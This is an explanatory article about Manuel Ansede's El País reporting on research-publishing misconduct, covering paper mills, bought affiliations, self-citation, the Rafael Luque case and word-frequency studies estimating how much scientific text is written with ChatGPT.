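# Manuel Ansede's El País reporting on AI-generated text and images in scientific papers

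## Manuel Ansede and the publishing system he investigates

Manuel Ansede, a former vet, is a science journalist at the Spanish newspaper El País who investigates misconduct in research publishing. Live Forever Club's short online profile, *Manuel Ansede*, lists a degree in veterinary medicine from the Complutense University of Madrid and a master's in science journalism from the Carlos III University, and names him as a co-founder of Materia, the science section of El País. Since 2023 some of his reports have dealt with generative AI, software such as ChatGPT or Midjourney that produces text or images. Many others have little or nothing to do with AI, but they involve the same incentives, and the AI stories are hard to judge without understanding those incentives.

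### How a paper gets published, and who gains

When a researcher submits a manuscript to a journal, an editor asks other researchers in the field to read it and advise on whether to publish it. This process is called peer review. Reviewers are unpaid and usually anonymous. *Peer review or science fiction*, from Universidade Lusófona, contrasts their unpaid work with the profits of publishers, which charge universities to read the journals and authors to appear in them. Some journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, which saves the editor time but also creates an opportunity for fraud, as one of Ansede's cases shows.

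The author pays an article processing charge to publish a paper that anyone can then read for free. *Science of the Total Environment*, a large environmental journal owned by the Dutch publisher Elsevier, charges $4,150 plus tax. Ansede reported this price in an article published on 28 November 2025, the text of which Le Crosnier reproduces in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*. Under the older subscription model, readers paid, so a journal full of poor papers risked losing subscribers. A journal funded by the charge earns more with every paper it accepts.

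The sums are large. Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis together took in over $7.1 billion from journals in 2024, and made over $14 billion in profit between 2019 and 2024, according to *The Drain of Scientific Publishing* (2025), an analysis by a team under the anthropologist Dan Brockington. (The English text of Ansede's article has the four companies "earning" more than $7 billion in 2024, which a reader could easily take for profit. It is revenue.)

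The author gets a line on a CV for that money. Arrilucea (2026) writes in *'Publica o muere'*, published that December, that Spain's promotion criteria still reward the number of papers above all. A year earlier, Ansede had reported that ANECA, the Spanish agency that evaluates university teachers for promotion, had changed its criteria to stop judging them by how much they publish. If both are right, the reform has not yet changed much in practice.

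Citations count too. Databases such as Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science track how often each paper is cited by others. Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, uses these counts to compile a list of about 7,000 Highly Cited Researchers, and the Shanghai ranking of universities uses that list. *Short 2022 Spanish Edition* (2023), a study of the list by the consultancy SIRIS Academic, estimates that a single researcher can change a university's position by up to 200 places. The ranking's other indicators are harder to move. A Nobel laureate, for instance, helps only the university where they worked when they won the prize. The easiest way for a university to climb is therefore to recruit a highly cited scientist, or at least to have one list it as their affiliation.

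This demand for papers supports paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless studies and sell places on their author lists. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* explains that mills write articles from templates, pay editors to let them through, or install one of their own people as an editor. It also warns that AI makes the template articles harder to detect. Older software, used to reword copied text and hide plagiarism, left cruder traces called tortured phrases, which are odd synonyms for standard technical terms. Bibliosistemas gives the examples "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Chatbots instead leave marker words, ordinary words such as "meticulous" or "delve" that they use far more often than researchers did before chatbots.

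Integrity sleuths, who search published papers for signs of fraud or error, do much of the detection, often as unpaid volunteers. One of them, Nick Wise of Cambridge, describes in Unlocking Research's *Data Diversity Podcast #3* how he found evidence that a paper mill had bribed editors, and says that journals removed at least tens of editors in a single year. If a sleuth persuades a journal, it retracts the paper, formally notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. The databases can impose a heavier penalty by no longer listing a journal, which leaves authors little reason to publish there if their employers credit only listed journals.

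### How much organised fraud there is

The best-known recent measurement of scientific fraud came in August 2025 from Luís Amaral's group at Northwestern University. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, published in PNAS, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) used indirect evidence because they could not count fraud directly. They compared how fast three groups were growing: 47,387 retraction records from the website Retraction Watch; 105,325 articles with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers mostly post problems they have found; and 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles from lists compiled by experts.

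| What they counted | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | about 59% |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | about 23% |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | about 21% |
| All scientific articles | 15 years | about 5% |

The yearly rates are calculated from the doubling times. Over a decade, something that doubles every 1.5 years grows about a hundredfold, while the literature as a whole grows by about 60%.

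The 1.5-year figure needs care, though, because it starts from a small base and counts only what experts have caught, and they have been looking harder. All the suspected articles together equal only about 0.6% of the 5.6 million articles that appeared in 2020 alone. Richardson and colleagues concede that changes in detection effort could produce spurious trends, and that large-scale fraud may have been there all along. They add that experts agree most paper-mill output remains undetected. The study therefore probably undercounts fraudulent articles and may overstate how fast their number is growing. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Organized scientific fraud is growing rapidly* (2025), Pere Puigdomènech, who chairs Catalonia's research integrity committee, called the study more robust than earlier work and thought it stated its limits well.

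The evidence of coordination is arguably the stronger part of the study, and it doesn't depend on the growth rate. PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could test whether particular editors had accepted more papers that later drew retractions or PubPeer comments than chance would explain, and whether those editors repeatedly handled the same authors' papers. They flagged 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total, who had handled 1.3% of its articles and 30.2% of its retracted ones. In a separate test, they linked 2,213 articles from many journals that shared duplicated images. Linked articles tended to share a year and publisher, as one would expect if paper mills place articles in batches. Journals had retracted only about a third of these articles.

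The group also followed one business, the Academic Research and Development Association, which advertises journals where it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus dropped a batch of them, the company replaced them on its website with new ones. Scopus eventually dropped a third of the Scopus-listed journals the company offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of Scopus journals overall.

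None of this measures AI-written text. Reese Richardson's comment on the study in Times Higher Education's *‘Sophisticated global networks’ undermining science, finds study* (2025) raises the subject, but only as a forecast, if a reasonable one. Richardson says that a community unprepared for existing fraud is "certainly not prepared" for what generative AI can do to the literature.

News from 2026 is consistent with this. Sánchez Caballero (2026) reports in *Fraude en los congresos* that in November a scientific society withdrew 1,400 conference papers at once because of links to paper mills. Checks at conferences can be looser than at journals. Universo Abierto's *La investigación fraudulenta no desaparece cuando se publica, sigue siendo citada* (2026) summarises a preprint by Federica Silvi and Leslie McIntosh of the company Digital Science, who found that patents, clinical guidelines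 and policy documents frequently cite the output of one suspected mill.

### Saudi money for a change of address

Ansede's best-known investigation concerns university rankings. On the front page of El País on 19 April 2023, he reported that Saudi universities were paying highly cited scientists abroad to name a Saudi campus as their main workplace. The chemist Mira Petrovic showed an offer she had turned down from King Saud University in Riyadh, which would have paid her €70,000 a year to change her entry in Clarivate's list and make two visits of about three days each. Others had accepted, including the chemist Rafael Luque, whom the University of Córdoba had already suspended for 13 years.

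The front page counts 11 such researchers in Spain. SIRIS Academic had reported the same number a little more cautiously in a study published nine days earlier. Eleven people on the list gave a Saudi institution first and a Spanish one second, but only seven of them had entered the list with the Spanish one first. The list alone doesn't show that the other four switched.

Damià Barceló, then director of the Catalan Institute for Water Research, had listed King Saud University as his main workplace since 2016. In Ansede's article of 27 April 2023, which Gallardo reproduces, Barceló denies that anyone offered him €70,000 a year. He says the offer was funding for a study of contaminants in Saudi crops irrigated with wastewater, and that he could not have collected samples there without the affiliation. The institute's 14 leading scientists were unconvinced and asked for his suspension while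 an ethics committee looked into the case.

None of this involves AI, and the practice was not new. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the journal Science had described a version of it in 2011. The number of researchers taking part fell after 2023. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Saudi universities suffer from purge of list of highly cited researchers* reports a fall from 109 Saudi-linked names to 76 in one year, and by December 2024 Ansede (2024) put the total drop since the first revelations at 76%.

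### A rector's self-citations

Juan Manuel Corchado is a computer scientist who became rector of the University of Salamanca in May 2024. Retraction Watch had questioned his citation record in 2022. Ansede first reported on it on 15 March 2024, when Corchado was about to stand for rector, and returned to it shortly before the vote. He had found a two-page conference abstract in which Corchado cited himself 200 times, and internal emails telling members of Corchado's research group which of his papers to cite. Corchado had said the self-citing documents were class exercises on a university website and called the coverage a politically motivated attack. Ansede disputes that reply point by point in *The seven lies of the AI expert who cited himself*. "Lies" is Ansede's own word and a strong one for a news report, though the conference abstract does contradict the account of class exercises.

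Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and Alberto Martín Martín of the University of Granada later concluded, in a report for the Spanish Committee on Research Ethics, that Corchado and his collaborators had cited his work "massively and irregularly". Corchado denied wrongdoing. In Times Higher Education's *Spanish rector ‘created citation factory to boost reputation’* (2024), he alleged a "smear campaign", said the report relied on imprecise databases, and complained that its authors gave him no chance to respond. The publisher Springer Nature then retracted 75 conference papers tied to his group, 14 of them his own, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Citation amplification machine*. A spokesperson for the group said that these were a small part of his work and that the accusations were malicious.

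The headline's "AI expert" refers to Corchado's field of research. The long lists of references were copied and pasted without a chatbot. But the computer scientist Felipe Meneguzzi, one of Ansede's sources, thinks working in AI helped Corchado, because so many people publish barely incremental work in the field that an implausible citation count stands out less.

### Journals for sale

At the start of 2025, Ansede reported on the ownership of journals. *Scientific Fraud* (Ansede, 2025), an extract from the El País report, describes a "shady business network" that apparently operates from a mansion outside Birmingham, the headquarters of Oxbridge Publishing House. According to Ansede, the network buys long-established journals, several of them Spanish, then raises the article processing charge and publishes many more papers with little regard to quality. The databases already list these journals,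 while a new journal would need years to earn a listing. The scheme makes money from fees and doesn't require AI. Martín and Delgado again did the research behind the story. Library Learning Space's *Study by two Spanish researchers exposes Oxbridge Publishing House’s ‘invasion’* (2025) reports that they compared the takeovers to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*.

### Fake reviewers at a giant journal

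Ansede wrote about Barceló again in November 2025, this time as a former editor-in-chief of *Science of the Total Environment*. Barceló had taken over in 2012, and within a decade the journal was publishing ten times as many studies, nearly 10,000 a year. On 18 November Clarivate removed the journal from its database. Elsevier had by then retracted some 50 studies by the Brazilian biologist Guilherme Malafaia, after finding peer reviews that used the names of real scientists without their consent.

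Malafaia says in his defence that the journal required six suggested reviewers per manuscript, and that he pasted in names he had already gathered without knowing whether the editors would use them. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that he also compared the language of the reviews on his retracted and unretracted papers in an open letter, and argued from this that the fake reviews had not benefited him. Elsevier told El País that no single individual was to blame for the journal's "systemic problems". Barceló, who had published more than 200 papers in the journal he edited, did not answer the newspaper's questions.

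This case does not involve AI either; the reviews were fake because their signatures were false. Delgado and Martín analysed the journal's output at the newspaper's request, and Delgado said its patterns might suggest publication fraud, "but this is speculation". Much of Ansede's reporting relies on these two specialists, so their agreement from case to case is not independent confirmation.

### Six retractions for a rising star

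The most recent case is Daniel Balsalobre, a professor of applied economics at the University of Castilla-La Mancha whom one website had ranked as Spain's top emerging scientist. Universo Abierto's *Seis investigaciones de Daniel Balsalobre, considerado el científico emergente número uno* (2026) credits the report, dated 17 November 2026, to Ansede. Three journals had retracted six of Balsalobre's papers over problems that included manipulated citations, possible undeclared conflicts of interest and irregular peer review. By 2023 he was publishing a paper every five working days, up from about two a year in 2015. He had also accepted more than 650 invitations to review manuscripts, and he recommended his own work in some of those reviews.

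Balsalobre denies any deliberate misconduct. He says he may have been too trusting and careless during a very busy period, that he broke with collaborators once he learned how they behaved, and that envy explains much of the criticism. His university has asked its research ethics committee for a report. ChatGPT appears in this story only as the topic of someone else's paper. That paper, on ChatGPT's use in higher education, received a recommendation to cite seven of Balsalobre's publications, all on environmental economics.

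## A chemist who wrote faster with ChatGPT: the Rafael Luque report of 2023

El País published Ansede's report on the chemist Rafael Luque on 31 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the front page on Saudi affiliations, and an English version followed in early April. The University of Córdoba had suspended Luque, then 44 and one of the researchers involved in the affiliations, for 13 years without pay. Luque said in the same story that he had been using ChatGPT on his papers, but the university did not suspend him for that.

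### Why Córdoba suspended Luque

Luque had a full-time, publicly funded contract at Córdoba. According to El País, the university punished him for also working as a researcher elsewhere, including at King Saud University in Riyadh and the Peoples' Friendship University of Russia in Moscow. The chemistry blog Chemjobber (2023), in *El Pais*, quoted a slightly different English wording, which said he was punished for signing his studies as a researcher at those centres. SIRIS Academic also gave incorrect affiliation as the reason. Neither complaint concerns AI or the quality of the research, but they differ slightly, because a second job takes up a professor's time, while a signature affects which university gets credit in the rankings.

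According to Chemistry World, tenured professors in Spain are public servants and need their university's permission to take another post. Luque told the magazine that Córdoba had refused him permission because of "irreconcilable differences" with the president's team. The university confirmed that he no longer worked there but declined to say more, citing privacy. Much of the public account of the dispute therefore comes from Luque.

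He attributed the suspension to "pure envy". In Pesquisa FAPESP's *Author of more than 700 articles suspended for 13 years*, he also denies drawing a salary from the foreign universities, and says they only reimbursed his travel and accommodation and funded his research. He predicted that Córdoba would fall 300 places in the Shanghai ranking without him. That looks doubtful, or at least late, because Córdoba had lost much of his contribution to its ranking long before the suspension. Luque had named King Saud University as his main workplace since 2019, and SIRIS Academic calculated that this switch had already lowered Córdoba by about 150 places, from 616th to 767th.

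Some later accounts are unclear about why Luque was suspended. Retraction Watch (2024) mentioned the suspension while introducing him as one of the most prominent paper-mill cases, and a reader objected in the comments that El País had attributed it to his outside posts. Nick Wise, the Cambridge sleuth, speculated to Chemistry World that the university may have used the breach of contract as a quick way to deal with concerns about Luque's work. The university did not clarify whether its research integrity committee would examine the papers.

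### One paper every 37 hours

Luque had published about 700 studies by then, mostly in green chemistry, which looks for less wasteful ways to make products such as drugs and fuels. El País counted 58 in roughly the first three months of 2023, or one every 37 hours. Pieuvre, a French-language Canadian news site, found 60 papers on Google Scholar for about the same period, so the figure doesn't depend on one newspaper's search.

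That figure is a rate of publication, though, and is little guide to how long each paper took, because many projects run at once and a paper with ten authors counts in full for each of them. Luque's output was also already high in 2022, when the database Scopus lists him as an author of more than 100 papers and reviews, about two a week. The early 2023 figure works out at four and a half a week, but the comparison is rough because the Scopus figure leaves out conference proceedings and book chapters, which the El País count may include.

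Antonio Echavarren, president of the Spanish Royal Society of Chemistry, called this kind of overproduction "absurd". Luque's group was not especially large, so a common explanation for such numbers, that the head of a big laboratory signs everything the staff produce, does not fit him well. The Paris chemist François-Xavier Coudert thinks that practice is open to debate. Ángel Delgado Vázquez, a specialist in publication data at Pablo de Olavide University, found that Luque had more than 1,600 co-authors, but fewer than 20 had signed 25 or more papers with him. Most of the others were occasional collaborators, some in Pakistan, China, Brazil, Ecuador and Vietnam.

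That pattern could come from wide and honest collaboration, or from people adding Luque's well-known name to papers to which he had contributed little. Delgado Vázquez asked why Luque had been singled out when several other Spanish chemists publish at similar rates.

### What Luque said about ChatGPT

Luque told El País that he had used ChatGPT to "polish" his texts since December 2022, OpenAI having released it to the public on 30 November. He said articles that used to take him two or three days now took one. Pieuvre quotes the remark at slightly greater length, and there he calls the previous few months very productive and gives this as the reason. Luque himself therefore linked the chatbot to his output, and he seems to have done so quite openly.

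At two or three days each, 58 papers would take 116 to 174 days to write, but the quarter had only 90. At one day each, they would take 58 days. If these figures are accurate, ChatGPT may have made the pace possible.

The dates make it unlikely that ChatGPT explains Luque's output in early 2023. Journals usually take months to review and publish a manuscript, so he and his co-authors had probably submitted most of the papers that appeared between January and March before ChatGPT existed. Any increase due to the chatbot should mostly have come later in 2023. Luque was also publishing about two papers a week before he had access to it. His co-authors presumably did much of the writing too, so it is artificial to calculate his output as if he wrote every paper alone.

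"Polish" is also ambiguous. It could mean correcting the English of a finished draft, which many researchers who are not native speakers pay an editor to do, or it could mean turning notes into paragraphs. Either could save one or two days per paper. Either way, Luque was describing the last stage of the work. A chatbot can't shorten the experiments in a chemistry paper, where someone has to make a material and measure what it does. It could write up measurements that nobody made, but Luque didn't describe doing that, and faster writing is not evidence of it.

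Review articles are a partial exception. They summarise other people's studies and contain no new experiments, so writing is a much larger share of the work and a tool that speeds it up helps more. Luque published reviews, and a journal later retracted at least one of them, though it dates from 2022.

The evidence for the time saved is Luque's own estimate. It is still useful because he gave it under his own name, when few researchers had had more than four months to try ChatGPT. Even an innocent saving of this size matters in a system that rewards the number of papers, because it lets someone who already publishes a great deal publish more, without adding to the time anyone spends checking the results.

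### The Telegram advertisement

Wise found that someone had offered authorship of one of Luque's papers for sale on the messaging platform Telegram, an allegation unrelated to ChatGPT. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Wise matched a Farsi advertisement from 2022 to a study published that year in Springer Nature's *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. The study is about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater with a catalyst made from sea mud, and several of its authors were in Iran.

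Sleuths make these matches by comparing advertisements with papers that appear later. Retraction Watch investigated a separate case with stronger evidence. The researcher Siddhesh Zadey posed as a medical student and asked an Indian paper mill about the fifth author's place on a forthcoming article. The mill replied that it was holding the place for another client, and the article came out about two weeks later with a name in that position. The places had cost between $290 and $400. That exchange ties a particular place to a sale, whereas Wise's match ties the ibuprofen paper only to an advertisement. The match is good reason to suspect that somebody bought a place on the paper, but it doesn't identify the buyer.

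When Retraction Watch asked MDPI about two papers from the Indian mill, the chair of the publisher's scientific board replied that direct links are hard to establish because the titles and numbers of authors in the advertisements do not immediately match those of the published articles.

Luque told El País that he would never buy an article, but admitted that he did not know some of the Iranian co-authors. Both statements can be true, because a seller might give a highly cited chemist a free place on a paper to make it easier to publish. Ross Mounce of the Arcadia Fund, a British charity, raised the related problem of "guest" and "gift" authorship, in which authors add a scientist from a more prominent institution who has done very little, sometimes for money. Nobody has shown that this happened with the ibuprofen paper, but it would explain how someone could appear on an advertised paper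 without paying.

### Strange phrases from before ChatGPT

The story's second sleuth, Alexander Magazinov, is a mathematician by training who works as a software engineer in Kazakhstan. He said that some of Luque's publications contained tortured phrases, the odd synonyms that rewording software produces. Luque denied any wrongdoing.

The tortured phrases point to software older than ChatGPT. A simple rewording program replaces words one at a time with synonyms from a list, and cannot recognise "breast cancer" as a fixed term. A chatbot chooses words that are likely in context, and after "breast" in a medical paper the likely word is "cancer". Using ChatGPT to polish a text full of tortured phrases would probably restore some of the standard terms.

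The best-documented odd phrase in Luque's papers is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist, which appears in the ibuprofen study. A Russian chemist who posts on PubPeer as "Paralabrax clathratus" pointed it out in November 2022, so the paper appeared before ChatGPT or, at the latest, in the month of its release. Magazinov then searched for the phrase and found it in several other articles, most of them with authors from Iran. By February 2025, a Google Scholar search for the phrase returned nearly two dozen articles.

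Magazinov guesses that the phrase came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" stands in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would join them. He suggests that an AI model may have picked up the phrase and put it into machine-generated text, which one network of fraudsters then copied from paper to paper. That model would have to be older than ChatGPT.

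Readers of Retraction Watch proposed a simpler explanation. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so a typing slip or a bad machine translation could turn "scanning electron microscopy" into "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not exist. One reader also pointed to a 2020 Iranian abstract that already contained the phrase. The translation theory seems the more likely of the two, since it accounts for both the Iranian authors and the intended meaning. When MDPI corrected another of Luque's articles, it changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy", as the theory would predict. A mistranslation need not involve plagiarism, but the failure of the authors, reviewers and editors to remove it is harder to excuse.

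Publishers have responded to the phrase very differently. MDPI kept Luque's article, with the wording corrected and some "irrelevant citations" removed. Elsevier defended the use of the phrase in a 2024 paper by other authors, where the editor accepted it as short for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures". Magazinov pointed out, with some scorn, that the material was bacterial cellulose. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen study.

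### The retractions

In 2023, critical comments on Luque's work were accumulating on PubPeer. They discussed the advertised paper and also alleged duplicated images, excessive self-citation and self-plagiarism (reusing one's own published text as if it were new). Luque acknowledged the criticism and promised to deal with the problems. At that point, journals had left most of the papers unchanged.

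El País later reported that eleven of Luque's papers had been retracted. Springer Nature's reasons are on record for two retractions from 2024, both in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. One retraction was of the ibuprofen study, which the University of Córdoba's research catalogue now lists under the title *RETRACTED ARTICLE* (Luque Alvarez de Sotomayor, 2024). *Retraction Note* (Shaheen, Khan and colleagues, 2024) covers the other, a review of graphene-based materials for removing phenol compounds from wastewater.

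The stated reasons are almost word for word the same in both notices. Springer Nature had investigated a group of articles and found problems that included compromised peer review, irrelevant references, "nonstandard phrases" and subjects outside the journal's scope. It joined the items with "or" and applied the list to the whole group, so a reader can't tell which faults it found in which paper. The ibuprofen study plainly had a nonstandard phrase, but the notice for the graphene review doesn't identify that paper's defect.

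Neither statement of reasons mentions AI, ChatGPT or invented data. The closest they come to a complaint about software is "nonstandard phrases". Both papers date from 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. The two statements don't show why journals retracted Luque's other papers, but they don't support the idea that his use of the chatbot led to his retractions.

One of the graphene review's authors, Awais Ahmad, disagreed with the retraction. Luque and four others did not respond to the publisher, and Luque did not answer Retraction Watch's emails about the ibuprofen study either.

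## Chatbot phrases and suspicious words: the report of April 2024

Luque told El País that he was using ChatGPT. About a year later, the newspaper reported that tens of thousands of other researchers were probably using it too, and that very few disclosed it in their papers. REDEF's *Excessive use of words like ‘commendable’ and ‘meticulous’* reproduces the article's English text without a byline. The latest event in the article dates from 8 April 2024, and Dataconomy (2024) had cited the article by 26 April.

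### Two chatbot replies in print

The most blatant examples came from two Elsevier journals. On 17 February 2024, *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a study of lithium batteries by a team in China. Its introduction began: "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". About three weeks later, a case report by researchers in Israel appeared in *Radiology Case Reports*. Bader, Imam and colleagues (2024), in *Successful management of an Iatrogenic portal vein and hepatic artery injury*, described the treatment of a four-month-old girl with damage to two blood vessels of the liver. One sentence of their text broke off and continued with a chatbot's standard apology for having no patient-specific information. (El País also mentioned an AI-generated drawing of a rat in a third paper.)

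In a post on X reproduced by Harris (2024), the integrity sleuth Guillaume Cabanac asked how the co-authors, editor, reviewers and typesetters could all have missed the battery paper's first line. David Crotty, a former editorial director at Oxford University Press, suggested some answers in The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog about academic publishing. Authors may add text when they revise a paper, and reviewers often reread only the passages they wanted changed. Text can also enter at the proof stage, after acceptance, and many journals outsource typesetting and don't read the final version closely. One commenter found the proof-stage explanation far-fetched and thought that some manuscripts don't get a careful review. Either way, the authors returned their proofs without noticing the line.

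Elsevier's policy, as quoted by Harris, allowed authors to use a language model to draft a paper if they declared it on submission. Crotty found both papers unchanged on 20 March. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Copy, paste, and embarrass yourself* (2025), the journal later retracted the battery paper after closer scrutiny turned up other problems, including images copied from another paper by the same group. Elsevier took down the case report at the request of its editors and authors, because the authors had not obtained informed consent for the patient.

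Stray chatbot text led to more serious findings at *PLOS ONE* as well. A study of Pakistani students contained the words "regenerate response", the label of a button beside ChatGPT's replies. When the journal investigated, it could not verify 18 of the references, and it found that the ethics approvals were dated after the authors had recruited their participants. It retracted the paper. Another journal had printed the same words in a study of distance learning and deleted them from its website without a correction notice.

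Such lines are very rare. Crotty searched the Dimensions database for three typical chatbot phrases in articles published since November 2022. Excluding articles about ChatGPT and AI, he found four among nearly 5.7 million. He also took Retraction Watch's list of 77 items and removed 32 preprints, book chapters and conference papers. He put the failure rate at 0.00056%, but that is the rate for the 32 items he removed. The remaining 45 give a rate of about 0.0008%, which is still fewer than one paper in 100,000.

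### How Gray counted

In *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024), the study behind the El País headline, Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, looked for subtler traces than a chatbot's greeting, which an author can delete. He took 12 adjectives and 12 adverbs from a list of words that ChatGPT overuses, which a Stanford group had compiled while studying peer reviews. He added 12 neutral control words, such as "red", "after" and "conclusion", and then looked up what share of each year's articles in the Dimensions database contained each word.

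Use of the control words rarely changed by more than 5% from one year to the next, and 2023 was no exception. Among the marker words, "meticulously" rose 137% that year, "intricate" 117%, "commendable" 83% and "meticulous" 59%. Nine of the 12 adverbs showed no unusual change, probably because the list came from reviews, where praise is more common than in papers.

El País wrote that Gray had analysed five million studies. The database he searched listed that many but held the full text of only about three-quarters, so he would have missed many marker words in the rest.

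The newspaper's figures are consistent with Gray's, though his percentages differ slightly because he measured each word's share of all papers. The number of papers containing "intricate" rose from about 50,000 a year to 109,000 (118%), and the number containing "commendable" rose from 6,500 to almost 12,000 (about 85%). The extra "intricate" papers amount to about 1.1% of the year's 5.3 million articles, and the extra "commendable" papers to only 0.1%.

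Gray counted papers with at least one word from a group, and then papers with at least two, because adding up the increases for each word would have counted many papers twice. The excess is the number of papers above his estimate of how many there would have been without chatbots. For that estimate, he raised the 2022 figures by 5% for single words and 11% for pairs, about the largest yearly rises he had seen before.

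| Papers containing | 2022 | Expected in 2023 | Found in 2023 | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of 10 words | 634,831 | 666,573 | 752,334 | 85,761 |
| At least one of 12 words | 1,000,870 | 1,050,914 | 1,116,686 | 65,772 |
| At least two of the 10 | 93,002 | 103,232 | 163,746 | 60,514 |
| At least two of the 12 | 207,512 | 230,338 | 296,073 | 65,735 |

"At least 60,000" is the lowest of the four results, 1.15% of the year's articles. The figure is cautious because Gray allowed for generous growth and could not count polished papers that contained none of his words. The true number may be higher, since the El País article also reported that about one in three scientists in a *Nature* survey, a year after ChatGPT's launch, said they used it to write studies.

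### Why the words convict nobody

The method can estimate chatbot use across a whole literature but cannot identify a particular paper. Of the 109,000 papers with "intricate" in 2023, around 50,000 would probably have contained it anyway, so accusing all their authors of using a chatbot would be wrong nearly half the time. Pairs of strong markers are more reliable. Papers with at least two of "intricate", "meticulous", "meticulously" and "commendable" rose from 3,045 to 16,950, which suggests that chatbots account for about four in five of them. The other 3,000 or so presumably reflect their authors' own word choices.

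Gray makes the same point, and adds that a paper without the words may still have been written with a chatbot's help. Gray, who is Scottish, also noticed that use of "outwith", a mostly Scottish word for "outside", had almost tripled in 2023. He uses the word in his own follow-up paper.

### ChatGPT in peer reviews

The Stanford group, led by James Zou, had asked how much of the text in peer reviews came from ChatGPT. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, examined reviews from four AI conferences, though El País mentions only two. In reviews from one of them, ICLR 2024, a sentence was 34.7 times more likely than before to contain "meticulous", a figure El País rounded to 35.

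The group gave ChatGPT the papers and the reviewers' instructions and had it write reviews. They measured how often each adjective appeared in those reviews and in real ones from before ChatGPT, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the new reviews. In tests on mixtures they had made, the estimated share of ChatGPT text was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. For the new reviews, the estimate ranged from 6.5% of sentences at a robotics conference to 16.9% at one on language processing. Using ChatGPT only to correct typos and grammar barely raised the estimate, so these figures reflect heavier rewriting. They found no significant increase at 15 journals of the Nature group.

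El País then wrote that ChatGPT use "was associated with lower quality peer reviews". The paper doesn't quite support this, because nobody graded the reviews. Liang and colleagues found more ChatGPT text in reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline, and in reviews without the string "et al.", which they used as a sign of citations. They also found more in reviews that closely resembled others of the same paper, and in reviews by people who reported low confidence or replied less to authors.

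Most of these are plausible signs of low effort. But a hurried reviewer might write a thin review with or without a chatbot, and the group said it could not show what caused what. It also declined to judge whether using AI for reviews is good or bad. Gray went further than El País and treated a correlation as a cause when he told the newspaper, "If we know that using these tools to write reviews produces lower quality results". He had been more careful in his own paper, which referred to signs of "a less involved author".

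### Polishing, translation and the grey area

Gray told El País that he thought few people had ChatGPT write an entire study and that most use was appropriate, such as finding typos or helping with translation into English. He worried about a "gray area" in which scientists let the chatbot do more and don't check the results. Ángel María Delgado Vázquez, who had also analysed Luque's co-authors, said that people around him in Seville mainly used ChatGPT for a first translation, which they sometimes left unchanged. An honest translation can contain the same marker words as an invented paragraph, so Gray's counts don't measure the size of the gray area.

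Gray also warned of a "vicious circle" in which new models train on papers that older models helped write and gradually get worse. Researchers call this model collapse. Gray did not test for it.

People may also pick up the chatbots' style. Jeremy Nguyen of Swinburne University of Technology in Australia calculated that the share of medical studies containing "delve" had risen from under 0.04% to more than 0.5%, and admitted that he uses the word more himself. If many researchers do the same, some of the rise in marker words will come from people writing without a chatbot.

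### What journals required

Gray blamed the uncertainty on journals, which "do not require authors to declare the use of ChatGPT". This was not true of all journals. Elsevier required a declaration. Wiley's guidance, which Gray's own paper cites, required one when authors used AI to develop content, but not for spelling, grammar and general editing. Gray later wrote in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) that publishers had begun in 2023 to converge on allowing the tools if authors acknowledged them.

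The main weakness of the disclosure rules is that most publishers exempted copy-editing. Authors decide for themselves what counts as editing rather than writing, so a reader can't conclude much from a missing declaration.

Gray's complaint that there is "very little transparency" is much better supported. He found only 1,551 disclosures among about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in Web of Science, or 0.06%. He also cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which researchers' answers implied that about half of all AI use went undisclosed. Some authors may not have needed to declare it, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

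### From 1% to 89%

The estimate of slightly over 1% is now mainly of historical interest. Gray repeated the analysis for 2024 with different words and put the excess at 12% of all papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), a study by Dmitry Kobak's group at Tübingen published in *Science Advances* in 2025, also compared how often words appeared with how often they would be expected to from earlier trends. It concluded that researchers had used chatbots on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The study covered more than 15 million abstracts, according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* (2025).

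In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Zou's group applied its mixture method to 1,121,912 papers and preprints dated up to September 2024. The study, which also forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found the most AI-modified text in computer science, up to 22% according to Gray's summary, compared with at most 9% in the Nature journals.

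The newest estimate is far higher than the older ones, partly because AI use has grown and partly because the method was corrected. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full text of nearly 1.2 million open-access papers and found signs of AI assistance in 52% of papers from 2024, 77% from 2025 and 89% from December 2025.

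Their example is the word "these". In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained it, while earlier trends predicted 33%. Under the older method, this difference would mean that chatbots had touched at least 17% of abstracts. But adding "these" to an abstract changes the count only if the word wasn't already there, and 67% of abstracts would not have contained it. The 17 points therefore come from that 67%, so chatbots must have touched at least 17/67 of abstracts, or 25%.

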